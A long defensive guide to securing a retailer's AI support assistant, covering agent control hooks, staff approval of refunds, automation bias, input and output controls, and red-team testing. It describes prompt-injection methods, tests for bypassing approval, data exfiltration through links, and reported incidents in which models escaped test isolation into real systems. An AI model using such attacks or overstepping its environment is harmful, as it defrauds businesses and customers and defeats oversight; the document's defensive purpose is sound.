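A retailer that rents a finished assistant may have nowhere to put its own gateway. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced as a donation in September 2026, addresses this. It defines how agent platforms provide hooks, points where separate code can apply a policy while the agent runs, so the same policy can move from one platform to another.

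NHIMG, a site on the security of software accounts, lists the standard's hooks at the start of a session, at tool calls, and when an agent reads or writes memory or starts another agent. The standard also covers event records in formats security teams already use, and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.

The standard gives the retailer a place to run its check, but the retailer still has to write the rule that takes the account from the signed-in session. Support for the standard also does not prove that every route to the account database passes through a hook, so the assessor should repeat the direct tests and try to reach the business systems by another path. The standard has commercial ties, since CIO Influence names Michael Bargury as a co-creator, and he co-founded Zenity, which sells security for agents.

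Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, also called ACS, with a similar purpose. If a supplier says its platform supports ACS, the assessor should ask which one and which hooks are switched on.

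## Checking approval by staff

The tool gateway can confirm that a coffee machine is on the customer's order and cost $400, but it can't check whether the machine arrived broken. For refunds above $50, the retailer leaves that judgement to an employee, who may miss a false claim.

An approval works as a control only if the employee sees enough to recognise an improper request and can refuse it without getting into trouble. Otherwise it is a formality, though the records can look identical. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the US regulator of company auditors, warns that a manager's sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a quarter with no known fraudulent refunds is weak evidence that approvers catch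 improper requests.

### From request to payment

Suppose a customer asks for the $400 back. The model outputs a refund call with the order line and a reason, and the gateway looks up the price. Because $400 is above the threshold, the gateway holds the call and creates an approval request. The model cannot waive the approval, since an attacker could otherwise get a refund by falsely telling the model that a manager had already agreed.

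The request has its own reference number and specifies the order line, the amount and the card that will receive the money. The employee's screen shows these details along with the carrier's delivery record, earlier refunds to the same customer and any replacement already sent, all taken directly from the business systems. The customer's photo and the assistant's summary appear underneath, marked as unverified because an attacker may have written most of what the assistant is summarising. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer never receives the agent's own explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

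The employee approves, refuses or asks the customer for more evidence. If nobody decides within 24 hours, the request lapses and no money is paid out. If unanswered requests went through, an attacker could flood the queue and wait for the 24 hours to pass.

When the employee approves, the payment software checks the approval before it pays. The approval must match the order line, amount and card, be less than ten minutes old, and not have been used before. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends a final check like this because an attacker might otherwise alter a transaction after approval or skip the approval step. Payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

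Finally, the system records the decision, the employee's name, the time taken and the facts that were on the screen. The tester can then try to break each step:

| What should hold | How to try to break it |
|---|---|
| The gateway decides whether a refund needs approval | Add a field to the $400 refund call that says a manager has approved it |
| The facts on the screen come from business systems | Tell the assistant that the machine cost $900 and the courier confirmed the damage |
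| An approval covers one exact payment | After approval, change the amount, the order line or the card |
| An approval works once | Send the approved payment twice at the same moment |
| An approval expires | Send the payment eleven minutes after approval |
| Only authorised employees can approve, and never for their own orders | Approve from a help editor's account, then from the account of an employee who placed the order |
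| No answer means no payment | Leave one request for 24 hours; stop the approval software while another is waiting |
| A refusal lasts | Ask again in a new conversation with a better story |

These tests can't show whether approvers feel free to refuse. The assessor should ask several of them when they last refused a request and what happened next. If the retailer ranks support staff by how quickly they close cases, every refusal that leads to an argument counts against the person who made it.

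### How well people catch bad requests

Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many improper requests, and that they do better when the screen gives them more to go on. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about actions that an AI agent proposed. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

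| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

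Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, because each screen had only 20 volunteers and the estimate is compatible with no effect. So the retailer should add the order history to the screen before working on the layout. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless to reviewers who didn't know about earlier steps. Similarly, a $400 refund looks fine to an employee who doesn't know that a replacement machine shipped yesterday.

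Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They saw far more unsafe requests than the retailer's staff would, and Hossain and colleagues expect approving requests out of habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports that concern, reporting that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts are probably harmless. If six of the retailer's 300 monthly requests were improper, an approver who made no mistakes would still approve 98% of all 300.

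Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no work of their own to protect. These limitations probably don't fully explain such a low refusal rate.

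For the retailer, the 17% is more worrying than the 5%. Its staff handle about ten requests a day, so they may never get as tired as testers who had seen 50 prompts. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar problem with only 18 decisions, all described in plain language. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds had to approve or deny each action of a simulated assistant during a day of email and travel. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Twelve approved $12 travel insurance and eleven approved a $25 airport lounge pass, although nobody had asked for either. But the money wasn't real, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

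*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also provides some evidence from real work. It examined 11,429 reviews that 400 repeat reviewers gave to code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more of the agents' code and put less effort into comments, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence of habituation, but better code from the agents could explain part of it.

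### When the assistant's opinion gets in the way

Even a well-rested, careful employee may trust the assistant's summary too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

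Training doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, but the trial suggests that awareness won't be enough.

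Specific warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. A comparable warning on the retailer's screen might be "third damage claim this year", as long as it comes from the order database.

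Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task closer to office work by asking 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Sceptics of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate participants had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones.

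The approval screen should not display "approval recommended", and refusing should take no more clicks than approving. If the retailer wants a written reason, it should ask for one whether staff approve or refuse.

### Choosing the threshold

With a $50 approval threshold, staff receive 300 requests a month, which take 10 hours at two minutes each. Suppose a $20 threshold raised this to 1,200 requests, or 40 hours. Automatic refunds would fall from 2,100 to 1,200 a month, and their maximum total cost from $105,000 to $24,000. If an attacker used up the daily limit of 100 automatic refunds, the loss that day would be at most $2,000 instead of $5,000.

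The retailer's net savings depend on how many of the 900 newly reviewed refunds are improper. If an hour of staff time costs $30, the extra 30 hours cost $900. If these refunds average $35 and approvers catch 90% of the improper ones, review saves an average of $31.50 per improper refund. At least 29 of the 900 must then be improper for the change to save money.

But approvers may not keep catching 90% when the queue is four times as long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second is more likely to get a malicious action approved. Suppose the longer queue raises the retailer's miss rate from 10% to 30%. Checking an improper small request would then save $24.50 on average. The approvers would also miss more of the improper large requests. If there are six of those a month, averaging $200,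 the extra misses would cost $240 a month. To break even, the retailer would need 47 of the 900 small requests to be improper.

The company can estimate the real number by checking a random 100 of these refunds after payment, which takes a little over three hours. Until then, $50 is a reasonable threshold. The company could also send a random 5% of smaller refunds to staff before payment. This would add 105 requests a month, or three and a half hours of work, and someone who buys only $49 items could no longer be sure of avoiding review.

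The retailer should let code make the decisions it can before asking staff to do more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes applying the rules that forbid an action first, then the rules that allow it, and sending a person only what is left. Code can refuse a second refund on the same order line, or approve a refund once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. If code used warehouse scans to settle 100 of the 300 large requests, staff could spend three minutes on each of the other 200 in the same 10 hours.

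People seem reluctant to decide such questions in advance. Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules for four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions outside its task, participants approved 66.8% of them.

### Planting test requests

To measure how often approvers miss improper requests, the assessor can plant some in the queue. Each one needs a realistic order history and must look like an ordinary request on the approver's screen. The payment software identifies the planted requests by their reference numbers and never pays them.

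Two senior employees should first independently judge each planted request against the written policy, and the assessor should keep only those both consider improper. Otherwise the test may measure disagreement about the policy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not.

The faults should vary in difficulty. In one request, the carrier's record might show that the parcel never left the depot, although the customer claims it arrived broken. In another, the fault might depend on an exception in the returns policy. Given the results of Beck and colleagues, the assessor should expect approvers to miss more faults of the second kind. A test with only obvious faults would make them seem better at catching faults than they are. A few requests should also include a moving story or an urgent deadline, because a real fraudster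 would supply one.

Staff should know that tests happen but not when. The assessor might plant 30 improper requests over three months, ten a month. If six of 300 ordinary requests each month are improper, the planted ones raise the improper share from 2% to about 5%. Planting all 30 in one month would raise it to about 11%, and approvers might start looking harder than usual.

If approvers refuse 27 of the 30 planted requests, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 27%. The retailer can't yet promise that its staff catch nine improper requests in ten, since the true figure might be closer to seven. Individual results are even less certain. If five approvers get six planted requests each, the interval for someone who misses one is from below 1% to 64%, so the retailer shouldn't use these results to rank or discipline anyone.

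A staff member who refused every request would get a perfect score, so the assessor also needs a senior employee to recheck a sample of the genuine requests that staff refused.

If staff wrongly approve 10% of fraudulent requests and each decision is independent, a fraudster who keeps asking has a better than even chance of approval by the seventh try. The system should therefore attach a refusal to the order line and send any second request to the support manager, who should see the first refusal on the screen.

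### Other ways to limit the harm

Approval relies on a person noticing a problem to prevent a loss. The retailer can often limit the loss in ways that depend less on staff attention.

A delay gives someone time to object, but only if the right person hears about the request. It suits account changes because the real owner can respond to a warning. It helps less with a false damage claim, because the customer wants the payment to go through and the retailer has no new information the next day.

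Making the action reversible works better for refunds. The retailer can offer store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, or wait for the warehouse to scan the returned goods. Waiting for the scan delays refunds for honest customers, so the retailer might do this only for expensive items.

Lower caps limit losses even when all staff are asleep. But honest requests above the cap go to the staff queue, so a cap set too low brings back the workload problem.

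Reviewing claims afterwards works well for small sums. An employee who finds a false $30 claim probably won't recover the money, but can block the next claim and tell the retailer which tricks are spreading. Later review is a poor substitute for prevention when a customer could lose an account.

The retailer could also use a second model as a reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A model reviewing refunds would read text that a fraudster may have written, so the retailer should let it flag or block requests but never approve a refund above $50.

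Staff need a combination of these measures when they change an email address by hand, since an attacker can also claim to have lost access to the old one. The account system should require a second employee's approval, then send a warning to the old address and the phone number on file, and wait three days before making the change. Anyone who receives the warning can cancel the change. To test this, the assessor asks staff to move a test account to a new address, lets them approve the change, and cancels it from the old address. The account should keep the old address.

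## Controls on what the model reads and writes

Planted text can do harm without causing a tool call or reaching an approver. In row 3 of the matrix, the more worrying of the two remaining harms was a reply telling a customer that a fraudulent courier email was genuine. That reply involves no tool call for the gateway to refuse, so any protection has to come from controls on the text that enters the context or on the reply itself.

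### Three controls on the same system

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, compared three such controls. They built a question-answering service on a very small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model and gave it a search index of 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They then attacked the service with an automated scanner called Garak, first with no control and then with each control in turn.

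Access control kept the personal data out of the search. Redaction replaced names, numbers and similar details in the retrieved text before the model received it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checked the finished reply against a policy file. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
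| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Prompts written by an attacking model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The results in the redaction column make sense because redaction removes data, not instructions. The guardrails column shows that one configuration failed, and Moulton and colleagues accept that more tuning might help.

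The results in the access control column are probably better than a retailer would get. The experiment hid the whole document store from everybody, while a retailer has to show customer A her own order and hide customer B's. It's also unclear why hiding documents would stop 500 direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. The paper's results section describes a control that denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model. That would explain why none of the injections succeeded, but it's a different control from hiding documents.

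Moulton and colleagues then estimated each attack's chance of success and simulated the losses in dollars, using ranges based on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. The expected loss was $313,712 with no control, $18,966 with access control, $134,425 with redaction and $312,256 with guardrails. At an assumed cost of $30,000 per control, each dollar spent on access control saved $9.83, compared with $5.97 for redaction and $0.05 for guardrails.

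The retailer shouldn't budget from these figures. If access control cost more than about $49,000, which is plausible with an old order system, redaction at $30,000 would give the better return. The calculation also compares the loss from one attack of each kind with a year's cost of the control, so it leaves out how often attacks happen. The attack counts are more useful, and they suggest that keeping data away from the model prevents leaks more reliably than inspecting the reply.

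### Nine controls and a fair claim for each

The example assistant can use nine controls on text, listed roughly in the order they apply. The class numbers and the letters E and P mean the same as in the matrix.

| Control | Attack classes | Type | A fair claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of help content | 5 | E for the rule, P for the editor's judgement | The search returns only wording that a named editor has approved |
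| Access rights at retrieval | 4, 7 | E | No passage enters a customer's context unless that customer may read it |
| Attachment handling | 3, 9 | E | From a photo, only "yes", "no" or "unclear" reaches the main model |
| Input filter | 3, 5, 7 | P | At its current setting, the filter catches at least 90% of a dated set of attacks and flags at most 1% of honest conversations |
| Model training | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | P | This dated model, in this assistant, follows at most 2% of the planted instructions in a dated test set |
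| System prompt | 2, 7 | P | The assistant breaks the stated rule less often with the instruction than without it |
| Removal of personal data | 4, 6 | E for dropped fields, P for recognised text | The context never contains a full card number or a date of birth |
| Escaping of markup | 8 | E | No window that displays a conversation runs code from it |
| Link and image restrictions | 6, 8 | E | No reply links to, or loads anything from, an address outside the approved list |

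The percentages are examples, and the retailer has to set its own.

### Help articles, access rights and attachments

The retailer can keep unapproved public questions out of the search by building the index from approved text only. A new question waits in a queue until an editor accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, the index stores the wording with its author, the editor's name and the date. If somebody edits the question later, the search keeps returning the old wording until an editor approves the new one.

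Code enforces the approval step, but editors can still make mistakes. An editor will probably notice instructions addressed to the assistant but may well miss a plausible but false phone number. The claim therefore covers only approval, not accuracy. Provenance, the record of where each text came from, limits the damage from a mistake because editors can remove everything the same account posted. OWASP lists both system prompts and inserted documents among the assets a security programme should protect, so changes to the prompt need an approver too.

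To test the rule, the tester posts a question containing an invented word, then searches for that word before approval, after approval and after an edit. Approval can't cover delivery notes, because the assistant needs them while handling a case.

Access rights at retrieval determine which approved text can enter each person's conversation. Search software usually cuts documents into passages, and each passage needs a label listing who may read it. The search uses the identity from the login system to discard passages the person may not read before it ranks the rest. This would have kept the staff procedures in the Quarkslab test away from the model, and so from the testers.

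The labels fail when engineers copy documents into the index without their permissions or don't update the index when a permission changes. The tester can add a staff-only document containing an invented word, search for the document from a customer's session, and check whether the word appears in the model's context. Checking only the reply would miss a confidential passage that the model read but didn't repeat. Access rights don't protect against instructions planted in a public passage, because everyone is allowed to read it.

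Code can check the photos that customers email by rejecting files that aren't images and limiting their size and number. It can also re-save each image to remove data hidden in the file, but this doesn't remove text in the picture itself, even if the text is faint. In a stricter design, a separate model with no tools answers two fixed questions: whether the photo shows the item ordered and whether the item looks damaged. Code then passes the assistant one of three permitted answers to each question. Text in the picture could still cause a false answer, but it couldn't carry an instruction into the main context. However, the assistant can't discuss the photo, and a customer who sends a PDF invoice has to wait for staff.

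### Input filters and false alarms

The input filter scores each incoming text for signs of an attack, and software flags any text above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on twelve defences, including four such filters. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of honest messages.

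Those attackers had large budgets, and the automated ones received the filter's score after each attempt, which the retailer's customers would not. Even so, more than 500 people in a separate competition beat every defence they faced, often with limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

A filter's false alarms can harm the retailer more than the attacks it misses. If it wrongly flags 1% of 40,000 conversations a month, it stops 400 honest customers, or about 13 a day. If another 40 conversations contain real attacks and the filter catches 36, only about one in twelve flagged conversations is an attack, and reviewers will soon expect to find nothing. At five minutes each, the 400 false alarms take 33 hours a month to review, more than three times as long as approving all the large refunds.

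The claim also has to make clear what the 1% is a percentage of. If it is 1% of texts, and the filter checks ten texts in a typical conversation, up to about 3,800 honest conversations a month could trigger the filter.

The retailer can make false alarms much less disruptive by withdrawing permissions instead of ending the conversation. A flagged customer could still get answers, but any refund would need staff approval. About one conversation in 19 leads to an automatic refund, so the 400 false alarms would send roughly 21 extra refunds to staff, which is 42 minutes' work at two minutes each. A few customers would also have to open a new chat to change their address.

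Anthropic's safety filters for Claude Fable 5 similarly pass flagged requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks, mostly science questions. These filters guard against dangerous knowledge, so the rate is weak evidence of how often filters for prompt injection would flag requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity and accepts that the filters will block some harmless uses. A wide margin is easier to justify for requests about hacking tools than for customers' questions about broken lamps.

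### Trained models and the system prompt

Suppliers make models more resistant to prompt injection by attacking them during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the original task. The defenders have to finish the task because a model that refused everything would resist attacks but be of no use. OpenAI then used the attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer.

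Nasr and colleagues tested older defences that had been trained on attacks prepared in advance. One let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Training against an attacker that keeps improving should generalise better, and recent results are far stronger, although they vary a lot between tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI published the system card (a report on the model's tests) for GPT-6 Astra. The model resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect attacks. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the security company Gray Swan had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

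Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows the same spread. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. On *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor that plants attacks in long office tasks, the rate for the same model was 10.0%. Rates for the other models ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. PromptArmor benefits from high rates and the developers from low ones, but the tests also differ in their tasks, attacks and number of attempts.

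How the model is used also affects whether attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without.

Newer models are not always safer. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a lower figure for GPT-6 Sol, released in October, than OpenAI had given for Astra a month earlier. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The retailer can use published rates to choose a model, but its claim must name the dated model version and be based on tests of its own assistant.

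Instructions in the system prompt are easier to add than these other controls but weaker against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested two ways of using the prompt to keep a model on the user's task. Against both, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks had success rates above 95%. Prompts work better against ordinary misuse. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

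The tester can measure an instruction's effect by sending the same 200 requests with and without it. If the results are the same, the retailer should rewrite or delete the instruction.

### Checking the reply

The surest way to keep personal data out of a reply is to remove it before the model receives it. The order-reading tool can return only the items, the delivery status and the last four digits of the card, so that no prompt can extract the full card number.

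Replies have to include some personal data. Software that removed every address, for example, would spoil answers to customers who ask where their parcel is going. A better check looks for email addresses, phone numbers and order numbers in the reply, and holds the reply back unless each one belongs to the verified customer or to the retailer. It would also catch a planted phone number, a remaining risk in row 6 of the matrix. But it is only probabilistic against an attacker, because a model following planted instructions could write the digits as words. Moulton and colleagues reported a perfect redaction score, but their experiment made 50 attempts on names and social security numbers, and social security numbers have a fixed format that software can recognise easily.

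Escaping makes a browser display markup characters as ordinary text instead of treating them as formatting or code. Before displaying a reply, the software replaces each of these characters with a code, such as `&lt;` for an opening angle bracket. The model's output can't affect this step, so the control is enforced, but only where the display code includes it. The tester should check the customer chat, the staff screen, the emailed transcript and any tool that displays old conversations. If the retailer wants bold text or lists, it can permit those formats and escape all other markup.

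Links and images need a separate rule because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let attackers take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported that xAI's Grok could be made to send users' personal data to an attacker's web address. The researcher's company had warned of the leak in June, but it was still unfixed.

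The example assistant has no tool for opening web pages, so its replies are the main way data could reach an outside address. The safest design lets the model choose a help article by number while code inserts the link. If the model writes links itself, code should remove any that don't lead to a short list of allowed destinations, such as the retailer's own site and the carrier's tracking page. The tester should also look for pages on those sites that forward visitors elsewhere, since a link to one of them would pass the check and still deliver data to a stranger.

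### When a probabilistic control is enough

Filters and trained models reduce the number of attacks that reach everything behind them. They also work where nobody can write a strict rule, for example against false delivery dates. Training adds no work for the retailer, and Gray Swan's attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models, which is a large gain.

The reason to enforce limits is still that an attacker can keep trying. By OpenAI's own figure for Astra, about two in every 1,000 planted messages would work. OpenAI doesn't rely on filtering either. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that the company now compares prompt injection to con artists deceiving employees.

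Each argument is right about a different harm. Suppose 1,000 emails in a month contain planted instructions, and the rates from PromptArmor carry over to the example assistant, which they may not. Gemini 4 Carbon would follow the instructions in 24 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 333. The choice of model makes no difference if the instructions are to change an email address, because the gateway blocks every such request that comes by email. But if they are to include a false statement in the reply, GPT-5.6 Sol would mislead 309 more customers than Gemini 4 Carbon.

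Automatic refunds fall in between. The gateway caps the loss at $5,000 a day, and a model that is harder to persuade reduces how much of that an attacker can collect.

An enforced limit also needs a sensible value. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent running a live vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The system enforced its minimum price throughout, but that minimum was $0.50. A minimum based on each item's cost would have made the first two attacks nearly worthless, and checking that the order belonged to the customer cancelling it would have stopped the third.

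The retailer can at least limit misleading replies by restricting what the model writes. When a customer asks whether a message is genuine, the assistant can send a fixed answer written by the help editors and hand the case to staff. The answer should advise the customer not to click anything. The model still has to recognise the question, and planted text might sometimes stop it from doing so.

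## Testing with attacks and reading the results

Several claims about filters and models include a percentage, such as a claim that the model follows at most 2% of planted instructions. These percentages depend on what the model does with an attacker's text, so the tester can't measure them with calls sent straight to the gateway and has to attack the whole assistant, from the chat window or inbox through to the business systems.

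### Deciding what counts as success

The tester should define a successful attack before the first attempt and, wherever possible, judge success by evidence from the business systems rather than by how alarming or reassuring the assistant's reply sounds.

| Harm | Evidence that the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stolen account | A changed address in the account database |
| Improper refund | A payment that the written returns policy forbids |
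| Leaked order | A detail from customer B's order in anything customer A receives |
| Misleading reply | A planted phone number or discount code in the reply |

To make leaks easy to find, the tester can give customer B a street name that exists nowhere else and search for it in the replies to customer A. An attacker may get the model to spell the name backwards, which that search would miss, so the tester should also search the context the model received. If the street name is in the context during customer A's conversation, the gateway has failed, whatever the reply contains.

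The tester should count attempted tool calls separately from completed harm. If the gateway blocks a refund call, no money is lost, but the attempt still shows that the attacker's text caused the model to make the call, which is what the 2% claim is about.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that defined success in a similar way. In 39 of its 41 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most of them, a language model also judged whether the final reply hid the action from the user. The retailer should also record whether the reply hides the action, because a customer who isn't told about a change is unlikely to object to it.

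### Building the test copy

The test copy needs the same model version, system prompt, filter settings, gateway code and limits as the live assistant. Its customers and orders are invented, the payment software runs in test mode, and the mail server stores messages instead of sending them. The tester lists every remaining difference, because each one could make the live assistant behave differently.

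The tester also has to reset the copy to its starting state after each attempt. Otherwise, the third refund test on the same synthetic customer will fail because of the limit of two refunds in 30 days, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model resisted the attack. A planted question left in the help index can also affect every later test. The tester should test the limits separately, without resetting the copy between attempts.

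### Checking that the copy is isolated

A test environment may have outside connections that nobody knows about. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one exercise, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic partly attributes the incidents to the models' tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, but believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

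An outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither company knew about the open connection, which it attributes to a misunderstanding between them. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed those records.

The example assistant can't browse the web or run code, so it is much less likely to break into anything. But its test copy could pay out real money or email a real customer. From inside the copy, the tester should try to reach the live payment software, the live account database, the live mail server and an outside web address that the tester controls. Every attempt should fail, and the tester should confirm this in the logs at the receiving end, because an error message in the copy may only mean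 that the request arrived but the reply was lost. The copy should also hold no live passwords or keys, so that a connection left open by mistake still can't be used to move money.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends checking isolation before every evaluation and allowing only one outside connection by default, to the model itself. For tests in which an AI agent does the attacking, it recommends that the agent's instructions state what it may attack. They should also forbid it to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, since that may be false. The paper also recommends having a monitor that can stop the run, and checking that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way.

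### Fixed cases, automated variation and skilled testers

Fixed cases are attacks that the tester saves and reruns after every change to the assistant to check whether an old weakness has come back. Automated variation changes each fixed case's wording, language, position or channel, which gives hundreds of attempts for little work. Skilled testers read the assistant's responses and change their approach, as Quarkslab's testers did after 129 refusals.

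*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the last group can matter. CAISI tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as they did office work in AgentDojo, the benchmark later used to test CaMeL. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

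The model is more than two years old, so neither figure applies to current models. The gap still matters because a company that had tested only with the existing attacks would have reported 11% instead of 81%. The method is also worth copying. The team developed its attacks on a random part of the tasks and measured them on the rest, so the 81% doesn't come from attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

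The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was much larger. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack worked against every model. Among the types of agent tested, attacks succeeded most often (4.8% of the time) against those that used tools in areas such as e-commerce and finance, which are the closest to a support assistant.

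These rates describe the competition better than they describe the models' security in daily use. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. However, they could plant only one message, and their experience varied. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026. The report also describes a new bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

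Dziemian and colleagues also found that who does the testing matters. A single participant produced all the attacks based on one template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The retailer should therefore hire at least two testers who work separately. It should give them the system prompt and the tool descriptions, since it has to assume that attackers will obtain these.

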